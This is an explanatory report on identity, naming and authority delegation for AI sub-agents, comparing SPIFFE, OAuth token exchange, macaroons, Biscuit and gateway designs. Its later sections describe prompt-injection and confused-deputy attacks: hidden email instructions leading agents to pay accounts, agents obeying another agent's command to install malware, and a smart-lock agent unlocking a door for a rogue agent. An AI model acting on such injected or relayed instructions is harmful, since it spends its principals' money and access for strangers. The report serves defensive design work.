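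*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same group, proposes an identity card that ties an agent to its developer, code package, operator and the setting in which it runs. Each of the four has its own signature, so an attacker who took over the operator's systems could not use them to claim a different developer or substitute other code. The agent signs its actions with a private key that the kernel protects, which addresses the shared-memory problem.

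InterSAGE also narrows authority in signed stages, starting with the developer and ending at run time, so a later policy mistake can't restore a permission that an earlier stage withheld. The threats it lists include a child that exceeds what its parent delegated and delegation chains of unlimited depth. Rampalli's draft has concrete rules against both. Besides the subset check and the lifetime cap, it lets the user's consent limit the depth of the chain or prohibit further delegation. If Alice allowed P to start children but prohibited those children from delegating, M could not obtain a credential for C.

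It is still uncertain how well such a system works in practice. Zou and colleagues call InterSAGE a positioning paper and leave proofs, benchmarks and deployment experience to later publications. The design also shifts trust to the kernel, since whoever controls it can sign as any agent on the machine. As long as the kernel never acts on text that strangers may have written, this is still better than leaving the keys with P, which reads such text from R.

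Companies can get part of the benefit without a new kernel by combining the separate containers and key relay described earlier with a platform that issues each child a credential. Children in separate containers start more slowly and can't share P's memory. Separation is probably worth these drawbacks for R and W, but not for a helper that sorts a list inside P's process and needs no outside access.

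## Naming agents nested inside other agents

Once M and C have their own credentials, the ledger's log can include their names, and an investigator will want to trace those names back to P and Alice. A path lists all of a child's ancestors, like the folders in a file's address. An opaque identifier is a random string, and the issuer records the parent in a separate signed field. A key-based name is the child's own public key. The table shows possible names for P, M and C under each design, with the random parts and keys shortened.

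| Agent | Path | Opaque identifier and signed parent field | Public key |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | `spiffe://example.com/p41` | `spiffe://example.com/8d31`, no parent | `aip:key:ed25519:z6MkrT` |
| M | `spiffe://example.com/p41/m2` | `spiffe://example.com/c07e`, parent `8d31` | `aip:key:ed25519:z6MkfA` |
| C | `spiffe://example.com/p41/m2/c1` | `spiffe://example.com/52ab`, parent `c07e` | `aip:key:ed25519:z6MkwQ` |

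These are the names that Alice's company would give. C's vendor may not recognize them and may have its own name for C.

### The SPIFFE identifier

The paths and opaque identifiers in the table use the SPIFFE format, which Kasselman and colleagues accept for agents. A SPIFFE ID is a URI, like a web address, and consists of a trust domain, here `example.com`, followed by a path. Whoever runs a trust domain chooses its name, and no central body registers these names, so two companies could pick the same one by accident. Each company's credentials would still fail the other's checks because the companies use different signing keys.

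The SPIFFE specification leaves the meaning of the path to the administrator. A path may be hierarchical, as in its example `spiffe://staging.example.com/payments/mysql`, or it may be a random string whose details are kept in a separate system. `/p41/m2` therefore shows that agent M is agent P's child only if the administrator of `example.com` uses paths to record ancestry. Another administrator could use the same path for a department and a machine.

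Software must support SPIFFE IDs of up to 2,048 bytes and should not create longer ones. If each level of nesting adds a slash and a 36-character random identifier, a path under `example.com` has room for 54 levels, so length is rarely a problem. However, OpenAI's multi-agent service, which also names child agents by path, sets no fixed limit on depth.

Each part of a path may contain only letters, digits, dots, dashes and underscores. This matters when a model chooses the names. If P's model could use a slash and name a child `m2/c1`, that child would appear to descend from M. Similarly, Cloudflare doesn't let developers call a type of child agent `Sub`, because `/sub/` separates parent from child in its web addresses.

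### Who vouches for the ancestry

Anyone can type the identifier `spiffe://example.com/p41/m2/c1` into a request. *Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026), an IETF draft on names for running software, requires services to accept an identifier only from a credential they have verified. Under SPIFFE, a credential is valid only if an authority in the identifier's trust domain signed it, and that authority must check everything it signs.

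A valid signature doesn't prove which agent started a child if the issuer signs whatever name a parent requests. A compromised M could ask for a child called `/p41/w3/x1`, which would then appear in the log as W's child. A careful issuer would take the parent's name from the parent's verified credential and add one new part to it. If the identifier is opaque, the issuer would fill in its parent field from the same credential.

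Key-based names need no issuer, but they prove less than issued names. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a protocol in which short-lived sub-agents use their public keys as names. A service can use the key in the name to check the sub-agent's signature. This proves that the sub-agent holds the matching private key, but not who started it. To show who did, the parent adds a signed delegation block to the sub-agent's token, naming both parties and the purpose of the task. Services reject a block with no stated purpose, though they can't check whether the stated purpose is true.

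In Prakash's example, an orchestrator delegates to a research analyst, which delegates to a short-lived child. Even the analyst's readable name, `aip:web:acme.dev/research-analyst`, leaves out the orchestrator, and only the signed blocks show the ancestry. Each block adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token, about ten times as much as one level of the path described above. Checking a token with five delegations still took less than a millisecond in Prakash's benchmarks.

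A parent could sign such a block for any public key, including the key of an agent it did not start. The block proves that the parent delegated work to the holder of the key, but not that the parent created the agent.

Even verified ancestry gives a child no authority. In OpenAI's service, the main agent is `/root` and a grandchild might be `/root/reviewer/tester`, but every agent in the tree has access to the same tools. In Cloudflare's framework, the parent can check each outside request before it reaches the child, so knowing a child's address may not be enough to use the child. The ledger likewise needs a separate rule or token to decide what M may read.

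### OpenClaw's session names

OpenClaw changed how it names children of children during 2026. In OpenClaw's May documentation, the name of a grandchild included its parent's identifier. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, by September it no longer did. If P, M and C ran under a configured agent called `invoices`, their names would have changed as follows:

| Agent | May 2026 | September 2026 |
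|---|---|---|
| P | `agent:invoices:main` | `agent:invoices:main` |
| M | `agent:invoices:subagent:c07e` | `agent:invoices:subagent:c07e` |
| C | `agent:invoices:subagent:c07e:subagent:52ab` | `agent:invoices:subagent:52ab` |

C's new name has the same form as M's, so it doesn't show that C is a grandchild. OpenClaw stores the ancestry separately. The default nesting limit rose from one level to five over the same months. This may have prompted the change, since a fifth-level name under the old scheme would have contained five random identifiers.

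Flat names are risky if software infers an agent's depth from its name. C would seem to be one level deep, so it could receive tools for starting children even though its real depth rules them out. In May, OpenClaw recorded each child's role at the start to prevent this. By September it kept that record only as history, and the current depth setting determined which tools a child had. If an operator changes the depth limit, an existing child can gain or lose the ability to start others without its name changing.

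The stored links can also go out of date. After a restart, an old link could make a finished child seem to be still running, so OpenClaw ignores such links after a set time.

The part after `agent:` identifies the configured agent that the child runs under, though it is easy to misread as the parent's name. A parent can start a child under a different configured agent if the operator allows it. If P started M under one called `ledger`, M's name would begin with `agent:ledger` and contain nothing that identifies P. OpenClaw still used this form in November.

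### Policies that match on a prefix

With path names, an administrator can write one rule for a whole branch of agents, including children that P has not started yet and that nobody could list in advance. Suppose the ledger admits every agent whose name begins with `spiffe://example.com/p41/m2`, so that M can read entries. The rule also admits C, which doesn't need the ledger, and any other child M starts. It also admits another child of P, `/p41/m20`, because its name begins the same way. Adding a slash to the end of the prefix would exclude `m20`, but it would also exclude M and still admit C.

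The same mistake can affect the trust domain. A rule that matches names beginning with `spiffe://example.com`, without a trailing slash, also matches `spiffe://example.com.other.example/p41`. The owner of the second domain would still need a credential that the ledger accepts, so this is mainly a risk when the ledger trusts several domains.

Rosomakho and Salowey require services to compare the complete identifier and advise against prefix matching unless a policy explicitly calls for it. That exception is reasonable for a branch whose agents all have the same job. A rule for M would be better based on a signed role in its credential, such as "ledger matcher", because C would not acquire the role just by being M's child. The issuer and the ledger would have to agree on what the role means, a problem that the SPIFFE specification raises for any extra information in a credential.

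Opaque and key-based names prevent accidental matches on ancestry, because related agents' names share only the trust domain or the type of key.

### Names that outsiders can read

A path such as `/alice/invoice-check/ledger-matcher/currency-checker` could reveal to C's vendor who asked for the work, what it was and how Alice's company divides it up. Cloudflare's sample address for a child, `/agents/inbox/user-123/sub/chat/chat-abc`, likewise contains a user's identifier. Rosomakho and Salowey warn against exposing such internal details but allow descriptive paths because these help with audits and daily operations.

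An opaque name hides these details, but the parent field still poses the privacy risk that Flanagan raised, because an outside service could link the requests of two children that both list M as their parent. The company can instead record the parent only in an internal registry, but then outsiders can't verify the ancestry. This is probably acceptable for C, since a currency service doesn't need information about M.

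### Reusing a dead child's name

P might start several ledger matchers in a day and call each one `/p41/m2`. If the ledger still had a permission for the first matcher, the next would inherit it, and the log would show them all as one agent. Rosomakho and Salowey advise issuers against reusing a name for a different workload, because this can lead to excess privileges and confused audit trails. They allow several copies to share a name when the operator means to treat them as one workload. One of their sample names puts an instance identifier after the role, so the role stays readable and the copies can be distinguished.

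Cloudflare's framework reuses names on purpose. When a parent asks for a child by name, it gets the existing child with its stored data, or a new child with an empty database if someone has deleted the old one. This works well for a chat that a user reopens, but it is riskier in Cloudflare's parallel research example, where the children are called `research-0`, `research-1` and so on. Unless the developer deletes them, a second batch of work will go to the same children, which still have their data from the first.

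Long random identifiers and fresh keys practically never repeat. A key-based name lasts only as long as its key, though, because in Prakash's protocol a new key means a new identity. This hardly matters for M, which may run for a few minutes. But if P changed its key halfway through its 8 hours, its requests would appear in the log under two names.

### A child that serves two parents

A path can show only one line of ancestors. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) explicitly assumes in its formal model that every agent except the main one has exactly one parent. It concludes that the parent-to-child links form a tree with the main agent at the root, provided that a chain of these links also leads from the main agent to every other agent. This second condition is necessary because two agents that were each other's parent would each have exactly one parent, but they would form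 a loop with no connection to the main agent.

The theorem also needs the main agent to have no parent. Cai and colleagues don't state this condition there, but it follows from their rule that a parent can only create an agent that does not exist yet. The rule also guarantees that the agents form a tree. P exists first, and each start adds one new agent and one link to it, so no agent can acquire a second parent.

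These links record which agent started which, but links that record which agent works for which need not form a tree. Suppose W also needs exchange rates and sends its requests to C, which M started. P now has working links to M and W, and each of them has one to C. P can therefore reach C by two routes, whereas a tree would have only one.

Cai and colleagues consider such sharing impractical because each session stays within its own conversation, such as a WhatsApp chat. This is plausible for chat agents, but other frameworks make sharing easy. In OpenAI's service, an agent can assign more work to an existing agent, and OpenAI's description does not restrict this to a parent and its own children. In Cloudflare's framework, code outside the parent can look up a child by name and call it.

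If C serves both M and W, its path is still `/p41/m2/c1`, so an investigator would attribute W's lookups to M. C can't have a second path for W's requests, because Kasselman and colleagues allow each agent only one identifier. Under Cai and colleagues' default rule, only an agent's direct parent or the main agent may stop it, so M could stop C in the middle of a lookup for W. If a child may have no more authority than its parent, it is also unclear whether M's permissions or W's set the limit for C.

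A parent that finishes early causes a similar mismatch. If M is gone by the time C finishes, OpenClaw can send C's result to P, which M was working for. C then reports to P even though M started C.

The simplest solution is for W to start its own currency checker, which restores the tree but requires one more credential. Sharing C may be worthwhile if C is slow to start or keeps useful data between lookups, but an opaque or key-based name then works better than a path. The name identifies only C, and each request can include a signed record of whether C is acting for M or for W.

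## Passing on part of the parent's authority

A name such as `/p41/r1` gives R no right to read Alice's mail. P has to pass that right on, and should not also pass on its rights to the ledger and the payment system. OAuth's standard procedure for this goes through the authorization server. Other token formats let P narrow a token by itself.

### OAuth token exchange

Under RFC 8693, the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, a program that wants a new token must send the authorization server a subject token, which identifies the party the work is for. It can also include an actor token, which identifies the party that will do the work. The program can name the service where it wants to use the new token and the permissions (OAuth "scopes") it wants. The server validates the tokens, applies its own policy and returns a new token, usually with a stated lifetime. If the server grants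 different scopes from those requested, it must list the ones it granted.

For R, P would send its own access token as the subject token, because that token's subject is Alice, and R's credential as the actor token. R could send the request instead, but it would then need P's access token, which carries the authority R isn't supposed to have. The server could return a JSON Web Token, which is a signed set of fields, with these contents:

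```json
{
  "iss": "login.example.com",
  "aud": "mail.example.com",
  "exp": 1796465400,
  "scope": "mail.read",
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.com/p41/r1",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://example.com/p41"
    }
  }
}
```

The first two fields identify the issuer and the only service that should accept the token, here the mailbox. The token expires at 10:10 UTC on December 5, 2026, which `exp` gives in seconds since 1970. The subject is still Alice. The outer `act` field identifies R, the current actor, and the inner one identifies P, which acted before R. Each further delegation would add a level, with the newest actor outermost. The standard requires an actor token for delegation. Without one, the new token could not identify R.

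A token for several services can easily grant too much, because every scope applies at every service. Suppose a child needs to read the mailbox and write to the ledger. A single token with the scopes `read` and `write` for both services would also let the child write to the mailbox and read the ledger. Two tokens, one for reading the mailbox and one for writing to the ledger, avoid this.

A subject token can include the standard's optional `may_act` field, which identifies a party that may act for the token's subject. This works for a helper that the issuer knows in advance, but it is less useful for R, which did not exist when the server issued P's token.

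### What a service may do with earlier actors

The mailbox can log both R and P, but of the two, only R may affect its decision. The standard requires a service to base access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". The mailbox therefore can't admit R on the grounds that P started it, or refuse R on the grounds that an agent further up the chain is untrusted.

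This rule makes sense because the chain is weak evidence. The authorization server must validate both tokens it receives, but the standard doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same task. A compromised P could combine Alice's token from the invoice check with the credential of an agent working on a different task. The server might then sign a record of a delegation that never took place. According to the IETF draft *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), a service that reads the chain also depends on the latest issuer to have preserved it faithfully.

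RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving or validating an actor chain, so *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six standard ways to carry the chain from one exchange to the next. For now, if P's position should limit what R can do, that limit has to be in R's scopes.

### Recording a chain without narrowing it

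Auth0, which sells login and authorization services, offers agent identities in an early-access feature. In an example from its *Agent Identity in Tokens*, a user logs in through a browser, and an agent exchanges the user's token for one of its own. The new token has the user as its subject, the agent as the current actor and the browser application as an earlier actor. It can also be tied to a cryptographic key.

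Auth0 allows at most five hops and requires the subject of the incoming token to be a user. P can therefore exchange a token while it works for Alice, but not one it received for a nightly job that runs without a user. An agent's name appears in tokens only after someone has linked the agent to a registered client, so R would probably need its own registration.

Both tokens in Auth0's example have the scope `read:data`, and the new one expires 100 seconds after the old one. In RFC 8693's delegation example, the scopes also stay the same, and the new token outlasts the subject token by almost an hour. These examples illustrate the format and are not recommended settings, but both exchanges are valid because the standard only suggests limiting scope and lifetime to prevent abuse.

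Muruaga (2026) writes in *Bounded Agents* that "recording a delegation chain is not the same as attenuating it". If R's token correctly listed Alice, P and R but had the scope `payments.release`, R could still pay out money. The log would show which agent had done it, but only after the payment.

Attenuation requires that a child's permissions be a subset of its parent's. P holds all four permissions in the invoice task, so R's single permission, to read the mailbox, satisfies the rule. If R started a child of its own, that child could at most read the mailbox, so no agent on R's branch could regain access to the ledger. The same rule applies to expiry times, folders and spending limits. An authorization server can enforce these limits at every exchange, but RFC 8693 leaves this to the server's policy.

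The exchange also creates no lasting link between the two tokens, so R's token keeps working after Alice revokes P's unless the server adds a way to link them.

### Macaroons

Requesting every child's token from the authorization server keeps control of policy in one place, but each request adds a delay, as South points out. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose permissions the holder can narrow without contacting anyone. The token consists of a random identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a code that protects them.

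The code comes from HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short value. Without the key nobody can compute the value, and nobody can work back from the value to the key. Suppose the mailbox has a secret key K and gives P a macaroon with the identifier n that is valid until 18:00. P wants R to read only the invoices folder, and only until 10:10:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  n)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "time < 18:00")
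s2 = HMAC(s1, "folder = invoices")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 10:10")
```

The mailbox computes the first two lines and gives P the identifier, the first caveat and s1. P adds two caveats, computes s2 and s3, and gives R the identifier, all three caveats and s3. When R requests a message, the mailbox recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with s3. It then checks every caveat against the request.

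R can read an invoice at 10:05 but not at 10:15, because both time limits have to hold. It could add the caveat `time < 20:00`, but that would change nothing. R would need s1 to remove the folder restriction, and it can't compute s1 from s3.

A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that nobody has revoked the token. This makes revocation possible but brings back a network request.

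Only a service that has K can verify the token. Prakash objects that every such service could also forge tokens. This does little harm if only the mailbox has K, because it could only forge tokens for access to itself. But if the mailbox and the payment system shared K, an attacker who took over the mailbox could forge a token to release payments. P therefore needs a separate macaroon from each service. Birgisson and colleagues also outline a version with public keys that avoids the problem. Prakash also objects that caveats can't express time limits or restrict a tool's parameters. This is too strong, because the example in the macaroons paper limits the time, the blocks of data and the client's network address.

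R's macaroon has the opposite gap to Auth0's example. It gives R less authority than P has, but it doesn't identify R, and it is still a bearer token. P could add a caveat that ties the token to R's network address or key.

### Biscuit

Biscuit is a token format that replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. Any service that has the issuer's public key can verify a token, but it can't create one. One token can therefore cover all of P's services. The first block, which the issuer signs, lists P's rights:

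```
right("mailbox", "read");
right("ledger", "read");
right("payments", "draft");
right("payments", "release");
```

To narrow the token for R, P appends a block with two checks:

```
check if resource("mailbox"), operation("read");
check if time($t), $t < 2026-12-05T10:10:00Z;
```

Each signature covers the contents of its block and the public key for the next block. P receives a throwaway private key with its token and uses that key to sign the new block, which contains a new public key. R receives the matching private key. R can add further checks, but it can't remove P's block, because it would need the private key that P used.

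When R asks to read a message before 10:10, both checks pass. If R asks the payment system to release money, the first check fails, even though the first block contains that right. R could append a block granting itself the right to delete mail, but later blocks can't increase the token's rights. Biscuit's documentation has a smaller working example with three files. A token that allows reading and writing is 249 bytes. After its holder restricts it to reading one file, it is 385 bytes. The library then refuses both a write to that file and a read of another.

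R's token still lists everything P may do, which exposes P's permission to release payments to the mailbox. A faulty payment system that read the first block but skipped the checks would also let R release money. If R instead had a token from the authorization server that contained only `mail.read`, the same fault would not let R release money.

Revocation is harder too, because the issuer may not know that R's token exists. South calls this problem largely unsolved for chains of tokens that agents have narrowed offline, and suggests allowing each token only a fixed number of uses. The services would have to count those uses. For R, a token that expires after ten minutes is probably enough.

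### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol, published in March 2026, combines Biscuit with the key-based names described earlier. The user or the user's system signs a first block that sets the permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and a maximum delegation depth, which is three by default. Each later block can tighten the permissions, spending limit and expiry time but can't loosen them.

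For a short-lived sub-agent, the parent generates the key pair and appends a block with fewer permissions, usually valid for a few minutes. The parent can keep a copy of the child's private key, which is also a weakness of Rampalli's design.

The spending limit applies to each token separately. In Prakash's example, a research analyst may spend 50 cents and gives its child a limit of 10 cents. The analyst could start ten such children, which could together spend a dollar even though each one satisfies the subset rule. Prakash leaves control of the total to the software that runs the agents. The same problem affects any limit on quantity, such as the number of messages an agent may send.

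The protocol added very little delay in tests. On a single machine, it added 0.22 milliseconds to a tool call that otherwise took 0.30 milliseconds. Prakash also timed ten runs in which an orchestrator delegated a task to a specialist, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In those runs, the protocol took up 2.35 milliseconds of about 2.7 seconds, or 0.086%. A real network would add more delay, for instance when a service has to fetch an agent's public key.

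Prakash then tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, and the protocol rejected every attempt. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds, including the use of a tool outside the token's scope. It didn't stop agents from delegating beyond the maximum depth or without stating a purpose. Ordinary tokens have no rules about either, so both failures follow almost directly from the design. The tests show that the software enforces its own rules, but not how it compares with OAuth, which Prakash leaves for later work. The protocol also doesn't try to stop an agent from misusing a permission it has.

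### Transaction tokens

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), a draft for the IETF's OAuth group, defines a transaction token, which keeps the same context attached to a request as it passes through a company's systems. According to another IETF draft, *Txn-Token Chaining Profile* (2026), a service issues the token when a request enters the trust domain. The token records who started the request, its purpose and its main parameters. Every program that handles the request checks the token, and none can change it.

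If Alice's request covered invoices from one supplier, the ledger could reject a query from M about another supplier. But M and W would receive the same transaction token, so the token would not give M less authority than W. Prakash criticizes transaction tokens for this reason. They work better as a supplement to a narrower token for each child. A proposed IETF extension adds information about the chain of agents.

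### Permitted actions that are harmful in combination

The subset rule limits individual permissions, but an agent can cause harm by combining permissions that are harmless separately. Muruaga's example is an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and send email to outsiders. If an attacker gets it to do both, it can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. Splitting the two permissions between R and another child doesn't solve this if P passes the text from one to the other.

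Muruaga's design, published in August 2026, sends every tool call through a gateway outside the model. The gateway keeps a signed record of the session, with the chain of agents, their permissions and budgets, and the types of action they have taken so far. When P starts M, the gateway works out M's limits from P's limits and from a policy for M's role:

- M's permissions = P's permissions ∩ the role's permissions
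- M's forbidden combinations = P's forbidden combinations ∪ the role's forbidden combinations

The first line guarantees the subset rule, and the second ensures that every prohibition on a parent also applies to its child. Budgets can only shrink, and whatever P has already used counts against M as well.

Before each action, the gateway checks that:

- the agent belongs to the chain;
- the action is within its permissions and budget and doesn't complete a forbidden combination;
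- the request belongs to the current session;
- a high-impact action has an approval for exactly that action;
- the log is available to record it;
- the action fits the task that the user or company declared at the start.

Muruaga proves that agents can't produce a forbidden outcome if the list of forbidden combinations is complete and the gateway handles requests one at a time. Removing just one pair of actions from the list raised the success rate of data-stealing attacks from 0% to 39.9%.

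That figure comes from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks hidden in text that an agent reads. On a second benchmark, AgentDojo, Muruaga simulated a compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool call after the first legitimate one, so the results didn't depend on whether the model resisted the attack.

| Attack | Benchmark | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
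| Stealing data | InjecAgent | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm through a single permitted action | InjecAgent | 100% | 60.4% |
| Sending data out | AgentDojo | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Deleting data or removing users | AgentDojo | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records, such as calendar entries | AgentDojo | 90.5% | 12.1% |

In the AgentDojo test, 18 of 609 attacks still succeeded. Fourteen of them used the same type of action as the user's own task, such as creating a calendar event, and the gateway couldn't distinguish the attack's action from the user's.

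The protection makes agents complete fewer user tasks. Across 949 combinations of tasks and attacks, the completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person approving high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused them.

The benchmark results are good evidence for the rule on combinations but weaker evidence about parents and children, because the benchmarks test agents that call tools. Muruaga tested delegation in 99 scenarios with two to eight hops. All had the expected outcome, but the scenarios came with the design's own software, and no outside team tried to break it. An attack that reads data in one session and sends it in another also gets through, because the gateway starts a new history for each session.

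A ban on contacting outsiders after reading confidential data would block the currency lookup in the invoice task, because M reads the ledger before C contacts another company. The task declaration can exempt that pair of actions, but the gateway would then no longer use the ban to stop M from sending ledger entries to C's vendor. A separate action type for currency lookups would allow a narrower exception, as long as the gateway or tool also checked that the request contained only an amount, a currency and a date.

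### Karp's argument against blocking delegation

Prakash's protocol and Auth0 limit how many times agents can pass authority on, and Biscuit lets a holder seal a token so that nobody can narrow it further. Karp (2026) argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that such limits often make systems less secure.

Karp gives the example of someone who may query and update a database and wants to run a query with a program they don't fully trust. Ideally, they would give the program a token that only allows queries, but they can't because they have reached the maximum delegation depth. They may then hand over their own credential, which lets the program make updates in their name. If they can't share the credential, they can still forward the program's requests as their own. In both cases, the log no longer shows who acted.

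Karp also objects that whether a fixed limit is high enough depends on how another organization arranges its work. A maximum depth of three may become too low when a partner adds a step for security. Karp would replace the ban with a request not to delegate, let people override it if they give a reason, and use the logs to improve the policy.

The argument draws on Karp's consulting experience, not on measurements. But the CodeMonkey case described earlier fits it, because the proposed fix would have shared the parent's whole `.netrc` file.

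This argument is less convincing for agents that read text from strangers. Karp expects most people to obey a policy unless it keeps them from doing their jobs. An attacker who controls R's model will not obey the policy, and can easily invent a reason for an exception. A company can also prevent some of the workarounds by keeping keys away from the model and tying each token to a key. Each token that an agent narrows offline is also another that the company may be unable to revoke quickly.

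The best reply to Karp is therefore to limit only offline delegation. Beyond a certain depth, an agent would have to ask the authorization server for its child's token. M could still get a token that lets a helper read one page of the ledger, so it would have no reason to share its own token, and the server could record the new one and revoke it later. The server could also refuse to delegate dangerous rights, such as the right to release payments. No depth limit can stop M from forwarding another agent's requests, but those requests succeed only if M's own permissions allow them, which is another reason to keep those permissions narrow.

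### Who decides how narrow the child's authority should be

Alice asked P to "check supplier invoices and prepare payments". A person would probably understand that W may draft payments but not release them. The subset rule allows W to do both because P is allowed to do both, so someone or something has to turn Alice's request into specific permissions.

P's model could choose each child's permissions, since it has the details of each child's task. P chooses R's permissions before any agent has read the mail, but it may choose W's after receiving R's report, which can contain text from a stranger. Hidden instructions in an invoice could then lead P to give W the right to release payments, and the subset check would allow it.

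Developers can avoid this by fixing the permissions for each role in advance, as Muruaga's gateway requires. A ledger matcher then gets the right to read the ledger regardless of what P's model has read. This works well for R, M and W, which do the same job every day. A child whose role the model has just invented may have no suitable policy, and a broad role for "general helpers" would defeat the purpose.

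South suggests that the user approve a task in ordinary language and that the system, possibly with an AI model's help, translate it into precise permissions. Ordinary rules then enforce those permissions even if the agent later misunderstands the task. But if Alice sees only her own sentence, she can't notice that the translation includes permission to release payments. If she has to check every permission for every child, she will probably start approving them without reading, a danger South also describes.

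Muruaga requires the user or company that starts the session to declare the task, and agents can't change the declaration later. The declaration lists the resources and actions the task needs and the resources that are off limits. This keeps hidden instructions in an invoice from widening any agent's authority, but the declaration must cover needs that no one has discovered yet. P may not know that it needs a currency checker until M finds an invoice in yen.

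Muruaga reports that Progent, another system for restricting agents' tools, now handles such changes by applying a policy update automatically if it narrows an agent's permissions and asking for approval if it widens them. On the AgentDojo benchmark, 1.0% of attacks succeeded under policies that Progent generated automatically, and none succeeded under policies that people wrote. Automatically generated policies can therefore stop nearly as many attacks as handwritten ones on a benchmark, although a company's own tasks may be less clear.

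The same approach would suit sub-agents. Before P reads any mail, the system could propose limits for the whole task, and Alice could confirm the few that matter most, such as "no agent may release payments". P's model could then choose narrower permissions for each child without asking her. If W later needed to release a payment, P would have to ask Alice, and the request should show the amount and recipient.

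## Confused deputies among parents and sub-agents

Narrow permissions stop R from releasing a payment with its own token, but R can still ask P, which is authorized to release one. If P complies, the payment system receives a valid request from an authorized agent and has no basis for rejecting it. P is then a confused deputy, a program led to use its own authority for a party that lacks it.

### Hardy's compiler

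The term comes from a case Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there recorded usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files in that directory. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file for its debugging output. One customer entered the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

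The customer had no right to change that file, but Tymshare had let the compiler write to it only to save statistics. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write.

Hardy finds problems with the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output anywhere in SYSX, but some customers might have legitimate access to that directory. It could check for the billing file's name and refuse to write there, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare eventually let programs state whether they were acting under their own authority or the customer's. This would have stopped the overwriting, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

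### When a program counts as a confused deputy

A deputy is confused when the requester lacks a right, the deputy has it, and the deputy uses it because of the request. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro stress that the compiler was entitled to all the access it used. It used that access for the wrong purpose, which a check of its permissions can't detect.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, turn the condition into a formal test. A program passes if at least one of two statements is true of every piece of data the attacker wants to change:

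- The attacker cannot influence its final value.
- The attacker could have written that value directly.

P fails this test if a stranger's email can change which payments go out, because the stranger can't send payments from Alice's company.

In *Confused deputy*, a mailing-list exchange, Leslie, Crockford and Karp (2026) discuss what counts as a confused deputy. Crockford gives the example of a deputy that hands over its private key when asked. Karp replies that this is a different problem, because a confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource that somebody else designated. If R names a bank account and P pays it, P is a confused deputy under both definitions. If R only reports that a manager has approved everything, and P then chooses what to pay, Karp's definition probably excludes the case. The company loses the same money either way, so the broader definition is more useful for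 agents.

### Three forms among agents

A child with its parent's full authority can use that authority to follow instructions in the text it reads. Suppose R has P's token and opens an email with a hidden instruction to pay a certain account. R calls the payment system, which accepts the token. The email's sender is the requester and R is the deputy. A derived identity that only allows R to read the mailbox prevents the payment because it narrows R's authority. A separate name alone would not stop the payment. Even if R can only read the mailbox, an attacker could get it to search for messages unrelated to invoices.

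A child with few permissions can also persuade a parent or sibling with more to act for it. R asks P to release a payment, and P does so with its own credential. Giving R a derived identity doesn't prevent this, and the payment system's log contains only P's name. The identity may later help investigators establish that R made the request, if R signs its messages and the company keeps them. They would still need a copy of the email to find out why.

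Finally, an agent can start a child that has rights the agent lacks. Suppose M can only read the ledger but can start a standing payment agent whose account can release payments. ZeroClaw's `delegate` tool and OpenClaw's option to start a child under a different configured agent both allow this. A derived identity prevents it if the issuer or the payment system checks that the child has no more authority than M. M could still send a request to a payment agent that is already running, another case of a weak agent persuading a stronger one.

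| Form | Example | Effect of a derived identity |
|---|---|---|
| A child with its parent's authority follows text it reads | R pays an account named in an email | Prevents it if R's rights are narrow; otherwise only shows that R did it |
| A weak child persuades a stronger agent | R asks P to release a payment | Prevents nothing; signed messages may later show that R asked |
| An agent starts a more powerful child | M starts a standing payment agent | Prevents it if someone checks the child's rights against M's |

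R's request to P is therefore the hard case, because the payment can go out even when every credential involved is genuine and as narrow as the designers intended.

### How readily agents obey other agents

How dangerous R's request is depends partly on whether P's model would comply. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested 18 models that were current in July 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Opus. The researchers tried to make an agent with access to a command line install malware. They delivered the instruction in three ways:

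- In the user's own prompt, it worked on 17 of the 18 models.
- In a document that the agent retrieved, it worked on 15.
- In a document that one agent read and passed on to a second agent with the command line, it worked on all 18.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, resisted the instruction in a document but carried it out when another agent sent it.

The researchers tested six versions of the prompt with up to three runs each and counted a model as vulnerable if a single run succeeded, so the 100% figure does not mean that the models always obeyed. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, and its developers had given it little security guidance. It received the bare command, without the persuasive text used in the other two tests. The study therefore shows that an agent set up to obey another agent can do serious harm, but it is weaker evidence that models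 trust other agents more than they trust people.

In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a smart-home example in which a user installs a search agent from an outside developer. The search agent has hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked. It can't do this itself, so it sends the request to the other agents, and a trusted smart-lock agent unlocks the door. The attack also worked when the search agent was honest and the instruction came from a web page. They reproduced the attack on two other agent frameworks but did not measure how often it succeeded.

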